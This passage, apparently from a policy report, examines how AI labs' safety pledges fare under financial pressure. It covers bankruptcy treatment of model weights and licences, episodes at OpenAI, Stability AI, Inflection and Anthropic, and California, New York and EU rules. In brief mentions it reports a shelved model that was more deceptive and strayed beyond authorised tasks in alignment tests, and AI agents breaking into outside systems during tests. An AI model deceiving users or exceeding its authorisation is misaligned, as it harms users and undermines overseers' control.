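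A secured creditor with a claim on the weights would have even more influence. It can't seize them while the halt on collection applies, but the Code entitles it to protection against a fall in their value. A model can lose value quickly as competitors release better ones, so the creditor could press for a fast sale or ask the judge to let it foreclose. At the auction, it can also usually bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. If it won, a bank or debt fund would own the weights and need someone to guard them.

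Baker Donelson cautions that standard descriptions of collateral may not cover model weights. Anthropic's large known chip financings give lenders claims on computing equipment, which raises a smaller security problem. Someone would have to make sure no copy of a model remained on the machines before those lenders took them back.

Unsecured creditors can take part through an official committee, usually made up of those with the largest claims. A lab's largest unsecured creditors would probably include its cloud suppliers. Google, for example, could sit on a committee reviewing the finances and sale plans of a company whose models compete with its own. Committee members owe duties to the unsecured creditors as a group and normally sign confidentiality agreements, but neither requires them to consider public safety.

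### Keeping and ending contracts

Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company choose which unfinished contracts to keep. To keep one, it must make up missed payments and show that it can carry out the contract in future. If it rejects the contract, the other side gets a claim for damages, which usually ranks with the company's other unsecured debts.

Rejecting a compute contract could relieve the pressure that minimum payments put on a lab. If the lab owed $40 billion in damages for the rejection, and unsecured creditors eventually received 20 cents on the dollar, the supplier would get $8 billion. The lab would lose the computing capacity, but it might not need all of it while its model was unreleased. It could reject a contract with an outside safety evaluator just as easily. The managers would make these choices within the lender's budget, and judges usually approve them if they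 make business sense.

The law prevents companies from transferring some licences, generally including non-exclusive patent and copyright licences, without the licensor's consent. Some courts also require that consent before a company in bankruptcy can keep such a licence for its own use, while others require it only if the company actually plans a transfer. Morgan Lewis lists the federal appeals courts that cover Delaware and California among the stricter ones. A lab incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco would probably file in one of those states, so the owner of an essential data set or patent could demand a high price for its consent.

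Losing the right to use a model is a greater danger to a start-up that has adapted someone else's. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) note that such a company often controls the adapted version and has the resulting files. A leading lab trains its own models, so it is less likely to lose that right, though its licences for data and software could still cause problems.

### Why a partner's licence can survive

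Section 365(n) protects a partner that has licensed technology from the bankrupt company. Congress added it in 1988, after an appeals court ruled that a bankrupt company could reject a licence and leave the licensee with only a claim for damages. The licensee can now choose to keep its rights for the rest of the contract if it continues to pay any royalties.

The law firm Baker Donelson thinks this protection probably covers a licence to model weights that qualify as trade secrets. It may not cover a contract that only gives a customer access to a model as a service. Without it, the customer would have to rely on *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that rejecting a contract is a breach and doesn't cancel rights already granted. That ruling wouldn't require a failed lab to keep its servers running.

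Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models lasts through 2032. If OpenAI filed for bankruptcy in 2028 and rejected the licence, Microsoft could probably keep using the models it already had for the remaining four years. It couldn't demand maintenance, and it probably couldn't demand models that OpenAI trained after the filing. The licence's safety guardrails might also continue if they define what Microsoft may do with a model. If they depend on OpenAI's staff approving each product, OpenAI might have no staff left to refuse approval.

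A sale of the company generally doesn't remove a licensee's rights under section 365(n), so a buyer of OpenAI's weights would probably have to share their use with Microsoft. A buyer that wanted to keep testing a model might be unable to stop Microsoft from releasing it.

Baker Donelson also advises licensees to negotiate for escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the source code or weights and releases it to the licensee if the developer becomes insolvent. Escrow makes sense for a customer whose business depends on one model. But if the model is dangerous, escrow creates another copy to protect and releases it to the licensee when the lab may be least able to check the licensee's security.

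### Is a safety pledge a claim?

A claim in bankruptcy is essentially a right to payment, including a right to a court order if breaking the underlying promise would also entitle the holder to money. A public safety policy normally gives nobody such a right, because the lab hasn't promised anything to a particular person in exchange for something. Nobody can therefore file a claim, vote on a reorganisation or demand that the tests continue as a creditor under the policy.

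A pledge can still have indirect legal force. If a customer's contract requires the lab to follow its published policy, the customer could claim damages for a breach. Regulators might treat a false safety promise as deceptive, and some statutes require a lab to follow what it publishes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already matter in negligence cases, because US courts ask whether a company's conduct was reasonable, not merely whether it was common. Someone injured by a model could use the lab's abandoned testing plan as evidence that it knew what reasonable care required. But they could sue only after the injury, and might have to share whatever money was left with the lab's other unsecured creditors.

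### Selling the weights

A company in Chapter 11 can sell its assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, often free of existing debts and other claims. The board proposes a buyer, usually after an auction, and the judge hears objections and decides whether to approve the sale. If a buyer acquires only the model weights and some equipment, the lab's charter, trust and safety policy stay with the old company. The buyer would have to meet the old pledge only if it agreed to, though a law could impose similar duties on it.

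The Bankruptcy Code bars a company from selling personal information in a way that conflicts with the privacy policy it had when it filed for bankruptcy, unless the court appoints an ombudsman and finds that the sale wouldn't break other laws. There is no comparable rule for safety policies, so a judge might examine a buyer's plans for a lab's chat logs more closely than its plans for the model.

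The genetic-testing company 23andMe went through this process in 2025. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, and the court appointed an ombudsman before approving a sale to a nonprofit linked to the company's founder. According to Baker Donelson, the court held that the formal privacy policy in force on the filing date applied, not the company's accumulated statements on its website. Even if Congress extended the same rule to safety policies, a lab could weaken its policy shortly before filing.

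A board can try to protect the pledge by choosing a careful buyer. Suppose one bidder offers $10 billion for the weights and another offers $9 billion and agrees to finish the tests. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could argue that the second bid is better overall. Creditors would object to giving up $1 billion. No court has decided how much a PBC's purpose should count in that dispute.

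The government may also influence the outcome, particularly if the buyer is foreign. In 2026 the US Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments" on security and cooperation, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. These commitments are between Anthropic and the government, so they wouldn't automatically bind a buyer of its weights. Commerce could try to negotiate new commitments with the buyer, but it hasn't published criteria for reimposing the controls.

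### Replacing the owners

Creditors may prefer to keep the lab together and become its owners under a reorganisation plan. Such a plan could remove protections that would be very hard to change outside bankruptcy. Delaware law lets a company carry out a court-approved bankruptcy plan, including changes to its charter and board, without a vote of its directors or shareholders. A plan could therefore cancel the special shares of Anthropic's trust and founders even if both objected.

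The bankruptcy judge would first have to find that the plan met the Code's requirements, including that the choice of new directors be consistent with the interests of creditors and shareholders and with "public policy". The trust could argue that removing an AI lab's safety body fails this test, but the argument would be new.

The Code also requires a reorganised corporation's charter to prohibit issuing nonvoting shares like those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. If those companies exchanged their claims for new stock under a plan, they would probably receive voting shares, and as two of the largest creditors they could receive many.

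### FTX's sale of its Anthropic shares

An investor's bankruptcy can also change who owns a healthy lab. FTX and its sister company Alameda invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021. FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing customers billions of dollars, and by early 2024 it held 7.84 percent of Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*. Anthropic was doing well, and recent fundraising talks and reports put its value at between $15 billion and $18.4 billion, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024).

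FTX asked the bankruptcy court on 2 February 2024 to approve procedures for selling its Anthropic shares, and Judge John Dorsey agreed at a hearing on 22 February. FTX's lawyer told him that the company was "selling everything and putting the money in the bank", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. The court added language to the order to address some creditors' concerns about their rights.

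| Sale | Shares | Approximate proceeds | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 29.5 million, to 24 buyers | $885 million | ATIC Third International Investment, of Abu Dhabi, for $500 million |
| About two months later | 15 million | $452 million | G Squared, a venture capital firm, for $135 million |

FTX raised about $1.3 billion for its creditors by selling Anthropic shares in two sales, at $30 a share. The Block reported that buyers in the first sale included the trading firm Jane Street, which bought $100 million of shares, and funds managed by Fidelity, which bought $50 million. Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares in $450 Million Sale* described the second.

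The sales had little effect on control of Anthropic because the shares carried no votes, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's founders could reject potential investors, although they weren't involved in the fundraising, and that the company had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. An Abu Dhabi company still bought more than a third of the stake. The court process was designed to raise money for FTX's creditors, and any limits on who could own part of an AI lab had to come from Anthropic's rights or from the government.

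FTX's creditors also gave up a large later gain. The stake would have been worth about $37 billion at the offering price, allowing for the roughly tenfold increase in the number of Anthropic's shares in 2026. A bankrupt investor generally sells when its creditors want cash, even if the lab would prefer it to wait.

Anthropic would have less control over a similar sale today. Investors can buy its Class A shares on the stock market without the founders' approval, and Class N shares sold by a bankrupt business partner would usually gain votes.

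## How safety pledges have fared under commercial pressure

No leading AI lab has yet had to choose publicly between keeping a safety pledge and repaying a lender. The closest evidence comes from a few episodes since 2023 in which a lab's promises conflicted with pressure from staff, competitors, creditors or a large customer. Of the labs involved, only Stability AI was clearly in financial distress.

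| Episode | Pressure | Contract rights | Pledge or safety body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and a share sale was in doubt | None known to have been used or threatened | The board kept its powers but lost three of the four directors who had used them |
| Stability AI, 2024 | Unpaid computing bills | Suppliers gave up claims in a rescue | No known change |
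| Inflection, March 2024 | High costs and a weak business | Microsoft bought a licence and a waiver | The pledges stayed with a company that had lost most of its staff |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | The cost of training models | Google bought a licence | No comparable pledge |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Competition | None known to have been used or threatened | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
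| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Loss of government business | The customer threatened to end its contract and used wider government powers | Anthropic kept its limits |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A planned launch | None known to have been used or threatened | OpenAI held the model back |

### The first three years of pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Also in May 2024,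 16 companies signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul. By March 2026, GovAI counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks.

These policies allowed exceptions, which grew wider. The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for imminent catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, the company could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. Both labs' safety standards therefore came to depend partly on how competitors behaved.

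Anthropic also made smaller changes. After the policy's first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model released under that standard. Both changes had practical arguments behind them, and nothing suggests that an investor asked for them, but Anthropic was changing requirements that it was having trouble meeting.

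### OpenAI's board and Microsoft's job offer

OpenAI's nonprofit board had unusually strong formal powers in 2023. It controlled the company, owed its duties to a mission of benefiting humanity, and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, who had no vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft had no seat on the board and no known right to block the decision. Within three days its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. On 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return.

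Those events are well documented, but how much Microsoft's contracts contributed to the outcome can only be inferred, because no public record shows how much they influenced the directors. Microsoft didn't need a contract right to hire OpenAI's staff, because California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable. But its existing rights made the job offer more credible, since staff who moved would have had Microsoft's chips to work with and, under its licence, OpenAI's existing models. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

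The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sale went ahead after he returned. Some employees probably signed the letter to protect the sale, but others may have acted out of loyalty or fear for the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, later said that staff had been told OpenAI would collapse unless he came back.

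Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever lost their board seats, while Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted for the dismissal, stayed. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. The nonprofit kept legal control of the company throughout, so the episode changed only who exercised that control.

It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. A law firm's review in 2024 concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, but Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The episode is therefore better evidence of whether a safety body can dismiss a popular chief executive than of whether it can delay a model. A month after the dismissal, OpenAI's new safety framework gave the board the right to reverse management's release decisions, though directors who remembered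 the episode might have been reluctant to use it.

OpenAI made a more specific pledge in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. OpenAI was not in financial distress at the time, but its products needed the same chips.

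### Rescues and departures in 2024

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, signed the White House commitments in September 2023, when it was already struggling to pay for computing power. Forbes reported that the company had expected to spend $99 million on computing that year, against revenue of $11 million. One of its investors, Coatue, pressed the founder, Emad Mostaque, to resign as chief executive. He left in March 2024, although he reportedly held the most controlling shares.

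In June 2024, a group of investors put about $80 million into Stability AI and installed a new chief executive and chairman. The Information reported that suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt and released Stability from another $300 million of future commitments. Suppliers can therefore make concessions when a lab has almost no money left to pay them. The new investors did not publicly ask Stability to weaken its safety pledges, but those pledges were so general that the new managers could have cut safety spending heavily without clearly breaking one.

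Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and was not known to be near insolvency, but it had few ways to earn back the cost of its models. In March 2024, Microsoft, an investor in Inflection, hired two of the company's three founders and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, with a smaller sum for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to give its investors a modest profit.

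The deal left Inflection's public commitments in place but with little to apply to. Those it had signed in July 2023 covered only new models more powerful than any available at the time, and after the deal Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses. Inflection was also a public benefit corporation, but its directors' duties did not cover the work of staff who moved to Microsoft. Those employees came under Microsoft's commitments instead, so the public may have lost little protection in this case, though a company with no pledges could have hired the same team.

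Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after most of its staff left. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, but Inflection was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments how they had kept their promises. Wang and colleagues note that only Inflection didn't respond.

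Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. In August 2024 it hired the two founders and part of the research team, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's models. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $2.7 billion. Character.AI had not signed the White House or Seoul commitments, so the deal doesn't show how such pledges fare. Character.AI then stopped trying to build leading models of its own. In late 2025, after families sued over harm to teenagers, it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The lawsuits had more visible effect on its safety rules than any known action by its investors or Google.

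In each deal the larger company got the lab's people and a licence without buying the lab. A safety pledge applies to the company that made it, so the larger company can get both without taking on the pledge, and nobody has to amend it or go through a bankruptcy court.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its RSP with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The company was far from financial distress. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) noted that it had just secured $30 billion in new funding.

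In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or hold back new ones, if its safety procedures fell behind. The table compares the last version before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), with its replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
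|---|---|---|
| A model in training needs stronger security than Anthropic has | "we will pause training" until the security is in place | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | The same promise | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" to make a strong case for safety, while the lead lasts |
| All close competitors can show strong safeguards | The same promise | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
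| A competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", and would then press for regulation | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain its reasoning |
| Thieves backed by a government could target the weights | Protection required at the highest capability levels | Protection recommended for the whole industry |

The two remaining promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The promises also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In that case, a policy like this would not require any of them to delay.

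Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. GovAI describes a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

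Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the new policy added some duties. The company must publish a list of safety goals, against which it grades itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine any risk report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Anthropic also clarified in April that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it, as any company is.

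Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered the change a broken promise, though he thought it better for Anthropic to announce it openly than to break the old policy quietly later. He argued that Anthropic could now be the first to cross a danger threshold, whereas the old exception applied when another developer went first. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people had relied on it and should hold the company to account.

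Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed revisions. That is a good answer to a charge of breach of contract, but a weaker one to people who joined or supported Anthropic because of the pledge. GovAI's researchers had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they came to view the update fairly favourably. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding similar reports.

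There is no sign that an investor used a contract right to obtain the change. The chief executive and the board approved it unanimously, according to a TIME article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust must therefore have voted for it. Anthropic's safety argument and its commercial interest both favored the change, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. In a cash crisis, executives could make, and might well believe, the same argument for releasing a model early.

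Anthropic later asked for the collective restraint its argument called for. On 4 June 2026, it published a paper on AI systems that improve themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares three days earlier. A call for everyone to pause is consistent with the February policy and requires little of Anthropic unless others agree.

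### Two limits that held

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon when it dropped the promise to pause. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco, covers the two together. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

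The Pentagon threatened to end a contract worth up to $200 million and to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that would restrict defence contractors' use of Claude. Anthropic still refused. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

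The contract itself was a small loss, worth little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The label was a much bigger threat, and Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors were trying to calm the dispute. The investors had no known right to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company kept both limits.

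Several things made these limits easier to keep than the promise to pause. They were narrow, and anyone could see whether Anthropic had given them up. They also concerned what one customer could do with existing models, so keeping them did not stop Anthropic from competing for other business. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract terms, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy alone. Mowshowitz similarly placed more hope in a lab taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. The new $30 billion must also have helped.

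In the other example, from September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

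OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market, and no partner is known to have used a contract right to force the release. Microsoft's licence may cover some unreleased models, but there is no public sign that Microsoft tried to offer this one. OpenAI's decision is the closest known example of the voluntary wait that a six-month delay would require.

Holding the model back probably cost OpenAI less than a six-month delay would have. OpenAI still had its existing models to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds their instructions is a poor product. A harder test would be a model that is popular with customers but could help someone build a weapon.

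### What companies can show for their White House pledges

Wang and colleagues studied many more companies but asked a narrower question. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it, and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, giving one point if the documents showed the company had met it and zero otherwise. The two agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest.

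The average company scored 53 percent. The table shows the highest and lowest scores, with those of Stability and Inflection.

| Company | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3 |
| Anthropic | 80.0 |
| Google | 76.7 |
| Microsoft | 73.3 |
| Inflection | 36.7 |
| Stability AI | 36.7 |
| Apple | 13.3 |

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and a company might keep quiet about its security for good reasons. Nor does a point prove good conduct, since the researchers awarded it even when a company's other behaviour seemed to contradict the commitment. Some points were automatic. For example, companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

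Protection of model weights was the weakest area. The paper gives the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Giving the software company Palantir zero in one calculation and full marks in the other would produce exactly this difference. On either figure, most companies had published nothing showing that they met any part of this commitment.

The scores are weak evidence of the effect of financial pressure. Stability and Inflection did poorly, but Adobe, which is profitable, had the same score, and Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 44.6 percent. Early signatories may have cared more about safety or had more time to publish documents. The researchers thought the commitments also suited the first group's businesses better.

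The study did not follow companies over time, so it can't show whether any of them did less to keep their commitments after running short of money. Only Inflection and Google earned a point for giving authority to their trust and safety teams. But the search covered documents from 2023 onwards, so some of Inflection's evidence may have described a team that had since left for Microsoft. The researchers recommended that future commitments require companies to report regularly on what they have done. They praised a web page that lists Anthropic's actions alongside its promises, which the company was still updating in July 2026.

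### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

The pledge or safety body lost force in three of five cases (OpenAI in 2023, Inflection, and Anthropic's promise to pause) and held in the other two. This count leaves out Character.AI, which had no comparable pledge, and Stability, where the effect is unknown. Three in five is not a reliable estimate of how often pledges fail under pressure. Even if the five cases were independent and drawn at random, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent.

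These five cases are known because a board fight became public, a company announced a new policy or someone spoke to a reporter, so they are not a random sample. Suppose labs faced 100 decisions like these. Outsiders could hear about three broken pledges and two kept ones, as they did here, whether labs broke their pledges in 20 of those decisions or in 80.

A lab may never disclose that it spent another month on tests, and it has a strong reason not to disclose that it shortened them. Four of the five cases also come from only two companies, and cases from the same company share leaders, investors and habits.

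The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of money. Both limits that held belonged to well-funded companies, but so did the promise that Anthropic dropped. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including labs' voluntary commitments, and similarly warned that six cases "support pattern identification, not causal inference".

To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of every occasion on which a lab considered delaying or restricting a model, along with its finances at the time and what it decided. Labs have the records needed but don't publish them. Anthropic could supply a small part of the list in its new risk reports, where it has promised to describe any notable departures from its safeguards and any safety goals it has missed.

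## Laws and contract terms that could protect a safety pledge

A safety pledge is more likely to survive a cash shortage if someone outside the lab can enforce it and the lab can't cancel it alone. A law or an agreement with a public official can meet both conditions. A private contract can too, but only if changing it requires the consent of someone who isn't short of money. Few pledges have this kind of support. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it compulsory.

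### How a law can excuse a broken contract

In 1871 a US railway settled with Erasmus and Annie Mottley, a couple hurt in a train collision, by promising them free travel for life. Congress banned most free passes in 1906, and the railway stopped renewing the couple's. The Supreme Court held in *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911) that the couple couldn't enforce the promise, because the 1906 law prohibited the railway from keeping it.

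The same principle could protect a lab that had promised a model to a partner. If a statute or court order prohibited the release, the partner couldn't force the lab to deliver, and usually couldn't collect damages unless the lab had accepted that risk in the contract. A lab that held the model back under its own policy would have no such excuse, because courts excuse obstacles outside a company's control and a company can change its own policy.

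A law excuses a lab only from contract duties that the law prohibits it from performing. A ban on releasing a model doesn't prohibit the lab from paying for chips, so it would still owe its minimum payments. If the ban caused the lab to miss a revenue target, an investor normally wouldn't have to treat the target as met.

Informal government requests offer less certain protection. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. Whether such a request excuses a breach of contract depends largely on the contract's wording. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court excused late deliveries of airliners after officials had informally pressed the manufacturer to put military orders first. The contract had a broad clause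 covering delays caused by government priorities, and a lab could ask its partners for a similar one.

A lawsuit against a lab can help protect its safety pledge only once a judge issues an order. *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a request that would legally bar OpenAI from some development if the court granted it.

### California's SB 53

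The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. This and the law's other main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

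If a lab's framework promises six months of tests before release, releasing the model after two months breaks the law. But the lab writes the framework and can reduce the promise to two months without official approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A lab short of cash could therefore rewrite its framework, release the model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later, though it must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day of release.

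In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. They consider it a first step and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and incident reporting.

SB 53's duty to comply may not cover a lab's best-known pledge. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate the law. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. That rule could apply to claims about either document, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

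The law bars a lab from signing any contract, including a financing contract, that stops employees responsible for critical safety risks from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general. A lender could still demand confidentiality about its loan, as long as the terms don't block these reports.

SB 53 would continue to apply if a lab entered Chapter 11, because federal law requires a bankrupt company to manage its property in line with state law. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a sudden fall in sales wouldn't immediately exempt the lab. But a fund that bought finished model weights might escape the main duties because it would not have trained the model, though further training could make those duties apply.

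The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, usually requiring death, injury or catastrophic harm. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into outside systems during tests.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

According to Davis Polk, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act close to California's law. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the differences include added rules on ownership disclosures, which could help officials notice when a new investor gains influence over a lab. Davis Wright Tremaine's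 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator also gets broad power to make and enforce rules. The regulator might use that power to limit last-minute changes to frameworks, though the act doesn't require it to.

Illinois enacted a similar law in 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois law adds mandatory independent audits, so an outsider may notice if a lab stops following its framework. All three state laws could face a federal challenge, and KPMG (2026) warned that federal rules might displace some of them.

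The EU's AI Act sets duties that a company can't remove by rewriting its own policy. Companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine the company if it refuses.

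A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a covered model, and go ahead only if they judge its risks acceptable. They can change their frameworks, but must record why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. Each company makes the first judgement about which risks are acceptable, but the Commission can challenge that judgement.

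| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab must follow | Its own published framework | Its own published framework | Duties in the act, which the code explains in detail |
| Changing the framework | Publish the change and reasons within 30 days | Much as in California | Under the code, send the change to the AI Office within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
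| Time in which Anthropic's SpaceXAI bill reaches that sum | 14 minutes | 14 to 42 minutes | About two weeks |

The New York figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The last row uses the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI once all the capacity is available. The EU figure is a maximum fine of about $1.5 billion, based on 2026 revenue of $50.3 billion if Anthropic earns as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

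The state penalties are tiny compared with the sums in financing contracts. California can fine a lab at most $1 million per violation, so it would need to prove 10,000 violations to match the roughly $10 billion that Google can still defer if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. Lawmakers had considered a maximum of $10 million before reducing it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but even that would have made little difference to a lab choosing between a fine and insolvency.

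A small fine can have larger effects through a loan agreement. Borrowers commonly promise their lenders that they will obey the law, so a lab that violated its framework might also breach the agreement. But many of these promises cover only violations that could seriously damage the business, and a $1 million fine alone would not do that to a leading lab.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

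OpenAI's October 2025 undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California give its safety committee stronger legal support than an ordinary policy would. California's agreement is a signed memorandum that neither side can end without the other's written consent (California Department of Justice, 2025). A San Francisco court would decide any dispute.

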